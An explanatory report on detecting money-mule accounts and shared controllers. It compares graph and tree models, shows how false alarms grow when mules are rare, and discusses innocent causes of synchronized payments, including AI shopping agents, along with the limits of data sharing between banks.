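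### Hiding what the bank learned later

A bank's records change once it has caught a mule. For example, the bank may freeze the account, which stops payments. A model trained on the whole history could learn to label accounts as mules when their payments suddenly stop. It would do very well in a test, but it would only find accounts the bank had already dealt with.

Ahmad and Deodhar therefore deleted fields such as the freeze date and the reason for the alert, and gave each account its own cutoff date. For a mule, the cutoff is the day before investigators flagged the account. The model uses only what the bank had recorded by then, and the same cutoff applies to transactions by neighboring accounts.

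An innocent account has no flag date, so Ahmad and Deodhar set its cutoff at one day before its last transaction. They acknowledge that this is a choice and that the model could learn any regularity in the cutoffs. Many innocent customers were probably still using their accounts when the data ended in July 2025, so their cutoffs would bunch in that month, while the mules' cutoffs could fall anywhere in the five years. The model might therefore distinguish mules partly by date rather than by behavior.

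The cutoff for mules is also late. It falls one day before the flag date, which is when the investigation ended, and most of the stolen money had probably left by then. So the test doesn't show whether the model would have caught the mules in time to stop the payments.

### What the test found

Ahmad and Deodhar tested the model on 14,110 accounts it hadn't trained on, including 373 mules. They compared it with RelGNN, another graph model, and with three *tree models*, which sort accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions about summary figures. The tree models had 58 figures per account, including the number of transactions and distinct counterparties, but no information about neighboring accounts.

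| Model | Mules caught | False alarms | Precision | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main graph model | 337 | 68 | 83% | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 80% | 96 | 338 |
| LightGBM (tree) | 222 | 58 | 79% | 98 | 282 |
| XGBoost (tree) | 236 | 88 | 73% | 99 | 281 |
| CatBoost (tree) | 229 | 98 | 70% | 96 | 281 |

LightGBM had the highest F measure of the tree models but caught 115 fewer mules than the main graph model.

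Part of that gap comes from where each model's threshold fell. LightGBM flagged 280 accounts, while the graph model flagged 405. If both flag their 500 highest-scoring accounts, the gap shrinks to 58 mules, which is still substantial.

In the first 100 alerts, the tree models did at least as well as the graph models. Ahmad and Deodhar consider 100 alerts a plausible daily workload for a small review team, so such a team might prefer a tree model. The graph models are more useful to a bank that can investigate more alerts.

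The graph model's advantage seems to come from using data on other accounts. When Ahmad and Deodhar gave it fewer nodes beyond an account's immediate neighbors, its PR-AUC (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) dropped from 0.815 to 0.746. The best tree model scored 0.733. They trained each graph model only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

They also split the accounts at random, so members of the same mule network could end up in both the training and test data. The model might be worse at detecting a new network than at detecting the remaining members of a network it was partly trained on.

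### When mules are rare

The 83% precision depends on a prevalence of 2.6%, and other banks' data suggest a much lower prevalence. *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Johannessen and Jullum, 2023) studied customers of DNB, Norway's largest bank, where investigators had opened a laundering case on fewer than 0.5% of the individual customers. In the data for *DELATOR* (2022), the Brazilian digital bank Inter had reported about two clients in 100,000 to the authorities. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection* gives a prevalence below 0.0035% for a large private lender in India.

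These figures include only people the banks noticed, so the true prevalence is probably higher. The Norwegian and Brazilian figures cover suspected laundering in general, not just mules, but 2.6% still looks unusually high compared with them.

The earlier estimate was for 100 mules per 100,000 accounts, and the next table gives estimates for other mule rates. We again assume that the main graph model catches about 90% of mules and flags about 0.5% of innocent accounts.

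| Mules in the population | Mules caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 452 | 493 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 495 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 495 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because almost all customers are innocent at every prevalence shown. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a bank with ten million accounts would catch about 9,000 mules and flag 49,500 innocent customers.

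The bank could avoid most of these false alarms by investigating only the highest scores. XGBoost's first 100 alerts contained 99 mules and one innocent account. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same rates would give about 27 mules and 7 innocent accounts per 100,000, a precision of 78%. But the bank would miss nearly three quarters of the mules. The precision estimate also rests on a single false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were five times as high, precision would be 42%.

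But some of the accounts counted as false alarms may belong to uncaught mules, so the model's real precision could be higher than the figure in the table.

False alarms may soon matter more to Indian customers, because innocent people could temporarily lose access to their money. Rules that take effect in July 2027 allow temporary holds on whole accounts as well as on particular amounts, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) reports that the central bank has set out a uniform procedure for these holds, meant to protect genuine customers from inconvenience.

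### Results from Norway and Singapore

Johannessen and Jullum's graph had about five million nodes, which stood for DNB's customers and the outside parties they traded with. Its links were payments and business roles, such as owning a company or sitting on its board. Their best model overall had these results:

| Share of suspicious customers caught | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 58% |
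| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 10% |

If 500 of 100,000 customers were suspicious, catching half of them would mean flagging about 2,440 people, nearly 2,200 of them wrongly. That precision of about 10% is far better than picking customers at random would give, but much worse than Ahmad and Deodhar's error rates, which imply 48% precision and 90% recall at the same prevalence. The rarity of suspicious customers therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies.

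The labels probably explain some of the difference. Johannessen and Jullum counted a customer as suspicious if investigators had opened a case, even if they later closed it without reporting anyone. Their payment data was also much coarser, giving only the number of payments and the total amount for each pair of parties over a year. The way Ahmad and Deodhar chose their cutoffs may also have made the Indian task easier.

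Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report results from live use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Their tree model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. Analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the bank's older system of fixed rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. (Elsewhere the paper describes 100 reviews a week for four weeks, which would be 400.)

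This is useful evidence of precision because analysts investigated new alerts as they came in. But they also read a language model's explanation of why each customer looked suspicious, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may influence the analysts' judgment.

The evidence on recall is much weaker. In a test on past cases, the model caught 82% of the mules among the cases that someone had reviewed. Nobody knows how many mules were among the tens of thousands of cases that weren't reviewed.

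### India's MuleHunter.AI

RBIH has also built a mule detector, MuleHunter.AI, that banks are already using. India's central bank governor announced it in December 2024, according to RBIH (2025). RBIH describes it as a machine-learning model that uses transaction and account details to predict which of a bank's accounts are mules. RBIH built it because fixed rules raised many false alarms and still missed many mules.

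By November 2025, MuleHunter.AI was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month and close to 20 banks had adopted it, the next governor said in Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025). A finance ministry answer reproduced by TaxGuru gives the number of banks as 26. Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that adoption was still incomplete in April 2026, when a senior official urged banks to use the tool.

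The monthly figure doesn't measure how many mules the tool misses. At a steady 20,000 a month, the tool would have found about 400,000 accounts by July 2026. That month, ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) reported that the government's cybercrime center had identified 2.74 million mule accounts. Most of the known accounts were therefore probably found in other ways, although the tool's monthly total may have risen as more banks joined.

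A central bank official also said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy with the tool, according to Moneycontrol. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. If one account in 1,000 is a mule, a program that judged 95% of mules and 95% of innocent accounts correctly would flag 95 mules and about 5,000 innocent accounts per 100,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would be mules. If the official meant that 95% of flagged accounts turned out to be mules, the result would be excellent.

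### Scoring accounts, not controllers

None of these results measures whether a model can identify which accounts share a controller. Ahmad and Deodhar state that their model scores accounts, not rings. Its scores don't show whether the 337 mules it caught worked for one criminal group or a hundred.

The model does use connections between accounts, but it follows them for only three steps through the graph, which limits what it can learn from them. In the invented payments table, accounts 2, 4 and 6 repeatedly paid the same payees at about the same time. Starting from account 2, the first step reaches its payment to W, the second reaches W itself, and the third reaches the payments that accounts 4 and 6 made to W. Accounts 4 and 6 themselves are a fourth step away, so the model doesn't reach them.

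Unless the accounts share an address or postal code, the model can learn that W, X and Z each received several payments at almost the same time, but not that the same three accounts made them. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for that repetition. Ahmad and Deodhar don't discuss this consequence of their design. Adding a fourth round might not fix it, because the model blends information from many neighbors and may not preserve which account did what.

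Another limitation is that the addresses in the data belong to the account holders. If a criminal buys fifty accounts from fifty strangers, the registered addresses will have nothing in common. A shared device or internet connection could reveal the criminal, but the model had no device data, and Ahmad and Deodhar had to discard the IP field.

Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that undetected rings cause a further problem. If a bank has never noticed a ring of 40 accounts, the training data label all 40 as innocent, and the model is trained to treat accounts like these as normal. If it flags one of them in the test, the flag counts as a mistake. Ahmad and Deodhar suggest treating such accounts as unlabeled rather than innocent, and scoring connected groups of accounts, but leave both ideas to future work.

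The other models have similar limits:

| Model or data | What gets a score | Information that might link accounts |
|---|---|---|
| RBIH data | Account | Shared counterparties, addresses and postal codes |
| OCBC, Singapore | Customer | Connections to other customers, including ones already reported |
| DNB, Norway | Customer | Payments and business roles |
| MuleTrack, India | Account | Not part of the published descriptions |
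| MuleHunter.AI, India | Account | IP addresses and devices, according to a news report |

OCBC's model had 47 features about a customer's network, but they seem to have mattered little. The three most influential features were the customer's age, their number of accounts and how recently they had opened one. The next twelve were measures of the customer's transactions, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out. A customer can therefore get a high score without any visible connection to another mule.

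DNB's data on business roles could show that one person formally controls several companies, but a mule's secret controller wouldn't appear there. The payment data contained only yearly totals, so the model also couldn't detect whether customers had acted at the same time.

MuleTrack, a 2025 method for India's instant-payment system, follows how an account's behavior changes over time. As Ahmad and Deodhar describe it, it assigns each week of an account's activity to a predefined state and models how accounts move between states. They charted one mule's activity in a similar way. The account alternated between weeks of rapid payments and weeks when money moved mostly in one direction, with occasional quiet weeks. This may help identify a mule, but following each account separately doesn't show who else is in the network.

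MuleHunter.AI may have the most useful data for finding a controller. George (2026), in the Malayalam-language newspaper *Mathrubhumi*, reports that it tracks IP addresses and devices. A bank could use these to group the accounts it flags, but using a device to judge one account doesn't test whether such groups are correct. Banks also share the mule accounts they identify through a registry, and *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) explains that they can check a new customer's name against it. The name in the registry would normally be the account holder's, so a controller who uses other people's accounts could avoid being listed.

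Bonato and Szava (2025), in *Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection*, scored groups of accounts using data from the Dutch bank Rabobank. They started with 83 payment cycles, in which money passed through three to six accounts and returned to the first. They ranked the cycles partly by how few links the accounts had, because they expected launderers to avoid standing out. The top three cycles contained only seven accounts in total, few enough for a bank to investigate easily.

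Bonato and Szava left shared payees out of their score because they didn't expect launderers' accounts to share many payees, which would require synchronizing payments across accounts. CopyCatch relies on controllers synchronizing their accounts. Bonato and Szava can't test which assumption is right because their data has no labels. The seven accounts might belong to one launderer, several people working together or friends repaying each other.

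Testing whether a model can find a controller would require cases in which investigators had established who ran each account. Such cases exist, including the Singaporean network of 276 accounts. A bank could use the model to group the accounts without giving it the investigators' conclusions, then count how often it put two accounts with the same controller together and how often it did so with two accounts that had different controllers.

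## When do unrelated customers act in lockstep?

Two accounts with different controllers can act in lockstep by coincidence, or because something external, such as a payday or a bank's own software, sets their timing. Coincidence alone rarely produces a large group of matching accounts, but external causes often do.

### Chance and common causes

Suppose 100,000 customers each pay the same five billers once in a 30-day month, and each payment falls in a random hour, independently of all the others. There are about 5 × 10⁹ pairs of customers and 720 hours, so the expected number of pairs who pay all five billers in the same hours is

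5 × 10⁹ / 720⁵ ≈ 0.00003.

At that rate, one such pair would turn up about every 3,000 years. The result changes completely if the customers have something in common:

| How the payments get their times | Pairs matching on all five billers | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Random hour of the month | 0.00003 | None |
| Random choice of ten hours on each bill's due date | 50,000 | About 8 |
| One bank scheduler pays for 10,000 of the customers | 50 million | 10,000 |

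The groups in the second row stay small because there are 10⁵ possible combinations of hours, or one per customer. If the detector required only three shared billers, there would be 1,000 combinations with about 100 customers each. If it flagged any 50 accounts with the same combination, it would flag practically everyone.

Requiring more shared billers solves that problem but doesn't help with the scheduler, because its 10,000 customers match on every bill it pays.

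### Paydays, schedulers and shared addresses

Unrelated bank customers often transact at the same time because their payments follow a shared schedule. Employers pay their whole staff on the same day, governments do the same with benefits, and banks carry out many customers' standing orders together. Batch processing may also give payments the same recorded time. The US automated clearing house (ACH), a network for ordinary bank transfers, settles payments in batches several times a day, as Catena's *Agentic finance stack protocols part 1 payment rails* explains. If a detector uses settlement times, thousands of unrelated payments in a batch will have exactly the same time.

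Investment services can also make unrelated customers act in lockstep. A robo-adviser, a program that manages portfolios for many clients, may adjust them all on the same day. A copy-trading service repeats one trader's orders in all the followers' accounts.

Sometimes one party does control the accounts, but for an innocent reason. A woman who pays her elderly parents' bills may run their accounts as well as her own, and a company may run one for each of its 40 branches. Treating these accounts as suspicious would be a mistake, even though the detector correctly identified a shared controller.

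Busy IP addresses, like those that slowed Cao and colleagues' daily jobs, can also make unrelated people look synchronized. Suppose the same 100,000 people each log in once a day from one address, at random times. With a one-hour window and a similarity threshold of 0.5, SynchroTrap would link any two people whose logins matched on at least five days of the week.

The chance of that is about one in 15,000 for any pair. But each person has almost 100,000 possible partners, so the average person would have six or seven links, and single-linkage clustering would join nearly everyone into one cluster. Facebook presumably used settings that avoided this, since its reviewers found no innocent accounts in their login sample.

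### Investors who trade on the same days

Share trading shows how much ordinary financial accounts act in sync. In *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011) used Finland's central register of shareholdings to study trades in Nokia between October 1998 and December 2003. They kept the 11,385 investors who had traded on at least 20 days, and recorded whether each one mainly bought, mainly sold or did both about equally on each day.

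For every pair of investors, they calculated the probability that so many of their trading days would coincide by chance. They made about 583 million comparisons, so they accepted a link only if that probability was below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Two investors who each bought on 20 of the 1,300 trading days would share an average of 0.3 buying days by chance, and would need to share at least nine to count as linked.

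Even under this strict rule, 3,118 investors (27%) were linked to at least one other. They formed 356 clusters, the largest with 527 members. Nearly three quarters of the linked investors were households. In 55% of the linked pairs, the investors matched in both buying and selling. A less strict rule linked 92% of the investors.

Tumminello and colleagues didn't investigate why the investors traded together. Some may have shared an adviser or a strategy, and some accounts may have had a common controller. The test also treats all trading days as about equally busy, so investors who independently react to the same news can look synchronized. Still, it's hard to believe that one party secretly ran most of these accounts. The two largest clusters, with 527 and 294 investors, would have exceeded SynchroTrap's 200-account cutoff, so a minimum cluster size doesn't prevent people who act together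 for an ordinary reason from being flagged.

Other markets show the same synchrony, sometimes on a smaller scale. *Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015) reports a network of 576 linked investors in Nokia, but the next largest network, for the paper company Stora Enso, had only 67. Daily data can't show whether investors would match within the shorter windows that Facebook used. At least some professionals do, since *Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market* (2016) found links between currency traders at an hourly scale.

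### One AI agent with many customers

A company that offers an AI agent to the public may soon place orders for thousands of separate people. In January 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Australia's first authenticated purchases by agents. One agent bought cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card and another booked accommodation with a Westpac credit card, but both purchases used the same language model, Matilda.

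Many such products now exist. Visa launched its Agentic Ready program in March 2026 and by July 2 had announced live purchases across Europe involving more than 30 card issuers, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026). The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists launches by Stripe, American Express and UnionPay in March and April. Robinhood introduced agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May. In November, Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

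It's less clear how much people use them. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that transactions on x402, a standard that lets agents pay for online services, had fallen substantially by July. The early volume may have come from incentives rather than real demand. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many consumers are reluctant to let agents spend their money.

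Whether a bank can recognize an agent's payment depends on how the agent pays:

| Payment method | Can the bank tell that an agent acted? |
|---|---|
| Card payment through Mastercard's Agent Pay | Yes |
| UK bank transfer started by an agent | No standard marker as of July 2026 |
| Customer's own login, phone and internet connection | No, the agent looks like the customer |

Agent Pay accepts only registered agents and sends their identity and authorization data with the payment, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025). In the Australian purchases, the card issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank could see that an agent had acted.

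Coulson (2026) describes the gap in UK bank transfers in *Payment choice, not cards by default*. She works for TrueLayer, which promotes bank transfers as an alternative to cards, so she had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. At American Banker's conference, a Truist executive described the case in the third row. Robinhood avoids the problem for its own agents by keeping their money in a separate account.

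A marker identifies the software but not the controller, so 50 payments with the same provider's marker may come from 50 independent customers or from one person with 50 accounts. The customers of a licensed agent are normally separate controllers, even if one program picks the exact times, because each customer chooses what the agent should do and can stop using it.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), warns that AI agents with similar models and goals could all pay at the same times or by the same routes. It presents this as a risk, not as something measured in consumer payments. It adds that language models are partly random, so two agents with identical instructions may act differently.

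Shared triggers may therefore matter more than shared models. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy the latest book on a topic at the best price as soon as it becomes available. If 5,000 customers gave one provider's agents this instruction, the agents might all buy a new book from the same shop within minutes of its release. After five releases, each bought from a different shop, the customers would share five targets and five narrow time windows, which is the pattern CopyCatch looks for.

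### Comparing accounts with a null model

A *null model* describes how alike accounts would be if they acted independently. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built one for social media by shuffling which posts, hashtags and links each account had shared. The shuffle keeps each account's level of activity and roughly preserves each item's popularity. The equivalent for a bank would be to shuffle which payees each customer paid, while keeping the number of payments each customer made and the popularity of each payee.

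In data on a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Less than 1% of random comparisons gave a similarity that high for the less active pair, but more than 90% did for the more active pair. Among equally active accounts, the typical similarity under the null model rose from about 0.2 for accounts that used hashtags ten times to more than 0.9 for those that used them 500 times. A single similarity threshold would therefore flag busy accounts because of their activity alone.

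Requiring a minimum amount of activity excludes quiet accounts. Silva and colleagues needed at least ten relevant posts from an account before they could test it, and only half of the roughly 10,000 accounts in their nine operations had enough shared activity. In the first Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 did. Under a similar requirement, a mule account that makes three payments before the bank closes it would not be tested.

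A null model can also explain away real coordination. Iannucci and colleagues compared four models of chance timing on 26 information operations:

| Timing that the model treats as innocent | Median F measure |
|---|---|
| The whole period in which anyone took that kind of action | 0.36 |
| Each account's own active period | 0.40 |
| Each account's daily and weekly habits | 0.24 |
| Each item's bursts of popularity | 0.18 |

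The last two models explain more of the synchrony among ordinary accounts, but also more of the synchrony within the operations. The last result is partly an artifact of the data, because many posts and links had only two users in the sample, which left the model nothing else to compare them to. But banks would face the same tradeoff. A model that accounts for a rush of payments on a due date won't flag the customers who create it, but it will also miss mules who pay at the same time.

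### Other ways to exclude innocent groups

A detector can give less weight to popular targets, as FRAUDAR does. Silva and colleagues multiply each use of an item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. With 100,000 accounts, a payee with ten customers gets a weight of 9.2 and one with 50,000 customers gets 1.1. The weight applies to both accounts in a pair, so it is squared when they are compared, and sharing the rare payee counts about 70 times as much as sharing the popular one. As with FRAUDAR, this makes a group that uses popular payees harder to find.

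A bank could also keep a list of known schedulers and ignore the matches they cause. Some labels that could help already exist. Since March 2026, US rules have required a standard description on employment-related ACH deposits, according to Firstar Bank's *2026 Q1 Payments Insider* (2026). Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

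But a controller can use the same services as everyone else. If 50 of the scheduler's 10,000 customers were mules, ignoring all its payments would hide them. It would be better to ignore only the times, because the scheduler explains why the payments went out in the same hour but not why 50 customers chose the same three obscure payees.

Finally, a bank could require a second kind of evidence, such as a shared device. If the timing and device tests each wrongly flag 1% of innocent customers, and their errors are independent, only 0.01% would be flagged by both. But if each test finds 60% of controlled accounts, requiring both would find only 36%.

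The errors often aren't independent, either. Members of a family may share a computer and pay the same school on the same day. An agent provider may run all its customers' agents from its own servers, so their payments would match in both time and IP address. Cao and colleagues suggest combining IP addresses with security cookies, which identify individual browsers. This would separate strangers who share an IP address, but it would miss a controller who uses a different browser for each account.

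The evidence on combining signals is mixed. Silva and colleagues ranked each account by its most suspicious partner and measured how often an account from an operation ranked above an ordinary one. Combining three kinds of evidence, instead of using only the strongest, raised this from about 63% to 72%. But when Iannucci and colleagues pooled seven kinds of action, their program mostly flagged ordinary accounts, with a median precision of at most 22% under any of the four models.

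### What false alarms cost

Fraud systems already stop some legitimate agents. The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade magazine, reports that older systems block agents' purchases because those systems look for unusual devices and buying patterns. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK. Of the respondents at banks, 52% said they couldn't tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% in other industries. Of all respondents, 31% blocked any agent they hadn't explicitly allowed.

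In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-prevention software, respondents put the average cost of blocking legitimate bots at $3 million a year per organization. The figure is rough, both because of Darwinium's commercial interest and because it rests on the organizations' own estimates. It also covers only lost revenue, not harm to customers. Someone whose account is wrongly frozen may be unable to pay rent or buy food, which is much worse than a declined purchase.

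Lockstep detectors can also make many of these mistakes at once. A model that scores accounts one at a time tends to produce scattered errors, but if a lockstep detector wrongly flags the activity of the bank's scheduler as criminal, the bank could freeze 10,000 customers' accounts on the same day. The bank could at least correct the mistake quickly, since recognizing the scheduler would explain all 10,000 matches.

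## What is missed when accounts are spread over many banks?

A lockstep detector can only compare accounts that appear in the same log. Facebook's log held every action on its own site, so a controller couldn't hide part of a group by moving it elsewhere. A bank has records of its own customers and one side of their transfers to and from other banks. It doesn't know what the people at the other end do with the rest of their money and has no record of logins at other banks.

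Suppose a controller runs 200 perfectly synchronized accounts, and each bank ignores groups of fewer than 20 to keep false alarms down. The table shows what happens as the controller spreads the accounts evenly over more banks.

| Banks used | Accounts at each | Matching pairs that some bank can see | Does any bank raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 19,900 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 | 3,900 | Yes |
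| 10 | 20 | 1,900 | Yes, just |
| 20 | 10 | 900 | No |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | No |

At 20 banks, no single bank can see more than 95% of the matching pairs, because the two accounts are at different banks, although the accounts behave exactly as before. The controller doesn't need to divide the accounts evenly. If each account goes to one of the 20 banks at random, the chance that any bank ends up with 20 or more is only about 5%. Assigning accounts by market share would be a mistake, though, because a bank with 30% of the market would get about 60 accounts.

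Banks could lower the threshold to ten accounts, but small groups are more likely to be innocent, as EvilCohort's results suggested. A shared device is better evidence than shared timing in groups this small, since ten accounts on one phone are worth investigating even if ten customers who pay the same shop in the same hour are not.

### What a single bank can still see

The payee's bank has a better view than the payers' banks. Suppose the 200 accounts all pay W, X and Z at the same times. If one bank holds all three payees' accounts, it receives all 600 payments and could find the whole group, even though none of the 200 are its customers. If W, X and Z use three different banks, each bank sees one burst of 200 payments to one payee, which might be a ticket sale, and none of them can see that the same 200 accounts paid together three times.

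Similarly, a single bank often sees only part of a chain of transfers. Suppose money passes from a source through two mules to a destination, and each of the four accounts is held at a randomly chosen bank out of 20 equally large ones. A bank sees a transfer if it holds the account at either end. There is only about a 14% chance that at least one bank sees all three transfers.

Deprez and colleagues measured how much a single bank misses in the smaller of their two synthetic IBM datasets. On average, the largest bank could see only 7% of a client's counterparties' counterparties. This limited view didn't make GARG-AML's results worse, but the method had no reliable signal at a single bank to begin with.

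In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) divided the same dataset's banks into 4 to 32 groups, or silos. With four silos, 65% of payments already went from one silo to another. They used *federated learning*, in which each silo trains on its own data and shares only its changes to a common model. When they discarded payments between silos, the model's F measure approached zero as the number of silos grew.

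That collapse exaggerates the problem, because real banks keep records of payments to other banks. Using those records raised the F measure by a median of 0.275 with four silos. With the records included, going from 4 to 32 silos lowered the F measure by only 0.008 and 0.028 for the two models with published figures. When each outside account's total counts of incoming and outgoing payments were also added, the results often matched those of a model trained on the full pooled data.

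This is encouraging for detecting laundering, but less so for finding a controller, because the models evaluate each payment separately. A count of an account's payments elsewhere doesn't show which other accounts made the same payments at the same times.

### What pooling added in tests

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, has run two of the main experiments. Its Project Aurora compared institutions working alone with national and cross-border monitoring (BIS, 2023). *Project Aurora* reports that joint analysis found up to three times as much money laundering as current methods, with up to 80% fewer false positives. The data were synthetic and covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts (BIS Innovation Hub, *Project Aurora Phase 2*).

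Aurora's baseline applied fixed rules to each bank's data separately. The improvement therefore reflects both pooling the data and replacing rules with machine learning, and the headline figures don't separate the two effects.

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, is a cleaner test because it used the same kind of model (XGBoost) throughout. Its synthetic data covered a year of UK-style retail payments, with eight banks, 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank had full data on its own customers. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers of the sender and receiver. In the combined version, banks added the payment system's risk score as an input to their own models.

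| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Each version flagged 1% of accounts, and about 1% of all accounts were illicit, so precision roughly equaled recall. Among 100,000 accounts, the banks alone would catch about 440 of 1,000 illicit accounts and flag 560 innocent ones. The combined version would catch about 490 and flag 510 innocent ones. The false-alarm rate would fall from about 0.57% to 0.52%.

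That gain is modest for a view of the whole network, but it was larger for schemes with many accounts at many banks. The project reports that detection accuracy doubled for some of them. A controller with 200 accounts at 20 banks would run this kind of scheme, so the average probably understates how much pooling could help against one. But the schemes were based on experts' descriptions, and the data contained no business accounts.

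Hertha also tested unsupervised models, which found only 6% of illicit accounts from the payment system's data, against 39% for supervised ones. The unsupervised model in the published results was Isolation Forest, a general method that looks for unusual records. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap are also unsupervised, but they look for accounts that act together, so the 6% may not indicate how well they would do. The payment system had an account, a target and a time for every transfer, which is what a lockstep detector needs, but the report doesn't describe running one.

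Swift, the interbank messaging network, ran a trial with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions (Swift, 2025). Swift says a jointly trained model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Some of that gain may come from more training examples rather than from connecting accounts across banks.

### Tests on real payments

Two studies used real payments from more than one institution, but neither shows how much pooling helped.

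*Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* used 1.1 billion transactions that five large Dutch banks had pooled through a joint monitoring company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). Removing the busiest 0.0001% of accounts cut the data to 510 million transactions. The paper's program then found 70% of the suspicious accounts that it and two comparison methods found between them.

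Tariq and Hassani called a flow "suspicious" when it met their own undisclosed criteria, not when investigators had confirmed a crime. They give no false-alarm rate and don't compare the pooled data with any one bank's, but their study shows that this kind of analysis is feasible on a national scale.

The other study, *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025), has some evidence on precision. Tian, Gong and colleagues used one day of transactions, 336 million in all, from the Chinese payment platform Alipay and the online bank E-Commerce Bank. They looked for money that leaves one account, crosses to the other institution in many separate payments and comes back together in another account.

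Each institution first lists, for every account, the cross-institution payments that trace back to the account or lead to it. If ten payments trace back to an account at Alipay and eight of those ten lead to one account at E-Commerce Bank, the two lists have a Jaccard similarity of 8/10. A high similarity suggests that the two accounts are opposite ends of one operation.

Tian and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 groups their program had found. In 59 of them, more than half of the accounts had been reported as illicit. Another 39 contained at least one such account, and two appeared innocent. One innocent group they describe was linked to a school collecting money. Tian and colleagues kept the total number of groups confidential, didn't estimate how many the program missed, and didn't run it on either institution's data alone for comparison.

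Even when banks pool their data, they miss activity outside the pool. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) describes a cross-bank method that traced the US part of a laundering loop but not the part that went abroad.

### What banks share now

Several countries already have ways for banks to share information about financial crime. Most of it concerns accounts or customers that somebody already suspects.

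| Scheme | What banks receive | Timed activity of unsuspected accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| UK mule tracing | Alerts about suspected mule accounts | Held centrally, but not shared with banks |
| India's Suspect Registry | Identifiers of suspects | No |
| Singapore's COSMIC | Details of customers who show several warning signs | No |
| US section 314(b) | Information relevant to a suspicion | Not routinely |
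| EU partnerships, from July 2027 | Information mainly about higher-risk customers | No |

The UK comes closest to Facebook's position of seeing activity across all the accounts. Mastercard's subsidiary Vocalink runs the infrastructure for Faster Payments, the country's instant-transfer system, so it can follow money across many banks. Its tracing service starts from a reported fraud and alerts the banks whose accounts the money reached. The same data could support a search for lockstep payments, but not for shared logins or devices.

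India's registry draws on complaints to the government's cybercrime portal. It would therefore help against a controller who reuses a known mule at a second bank, but not against one who uses 200 people whom nobody has reported.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore launched COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks, which can ask or warn each other about a customer whose behavior meets set criteria. It initially focused on shell companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation, not personal mule accounts. Combining data across banks can reveal networks like the one in Singapore that had 276 mule accounts at eight banks.

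Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered US institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. The information can include transactions, so two banks could compare the timing of payments in a particular case. But sharing is voluntary and requires suspicion, so the law doesn't create a continuous feed of everyone's payments.

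Banks may also have commercial reasons not to take part. According to a conference abstract published by NIST, the US standards agency, financial institutions' participation in such efforts is "still scarce", partly because they worry about revealing competition-sensitive information.

Article 75 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow information-sharing partnerships from July 2027, but will restrict them mainly to customers who are associated with higher risk or about whom a bank needs more information to judge the risk. TMNL, the Dutch banks' joint monitoring project, pooled transactions first and looked for suspicious patterns afterward, which doesn't fit that restriction. The banks decided in 2024 to wind down the joint monitoring in that form.

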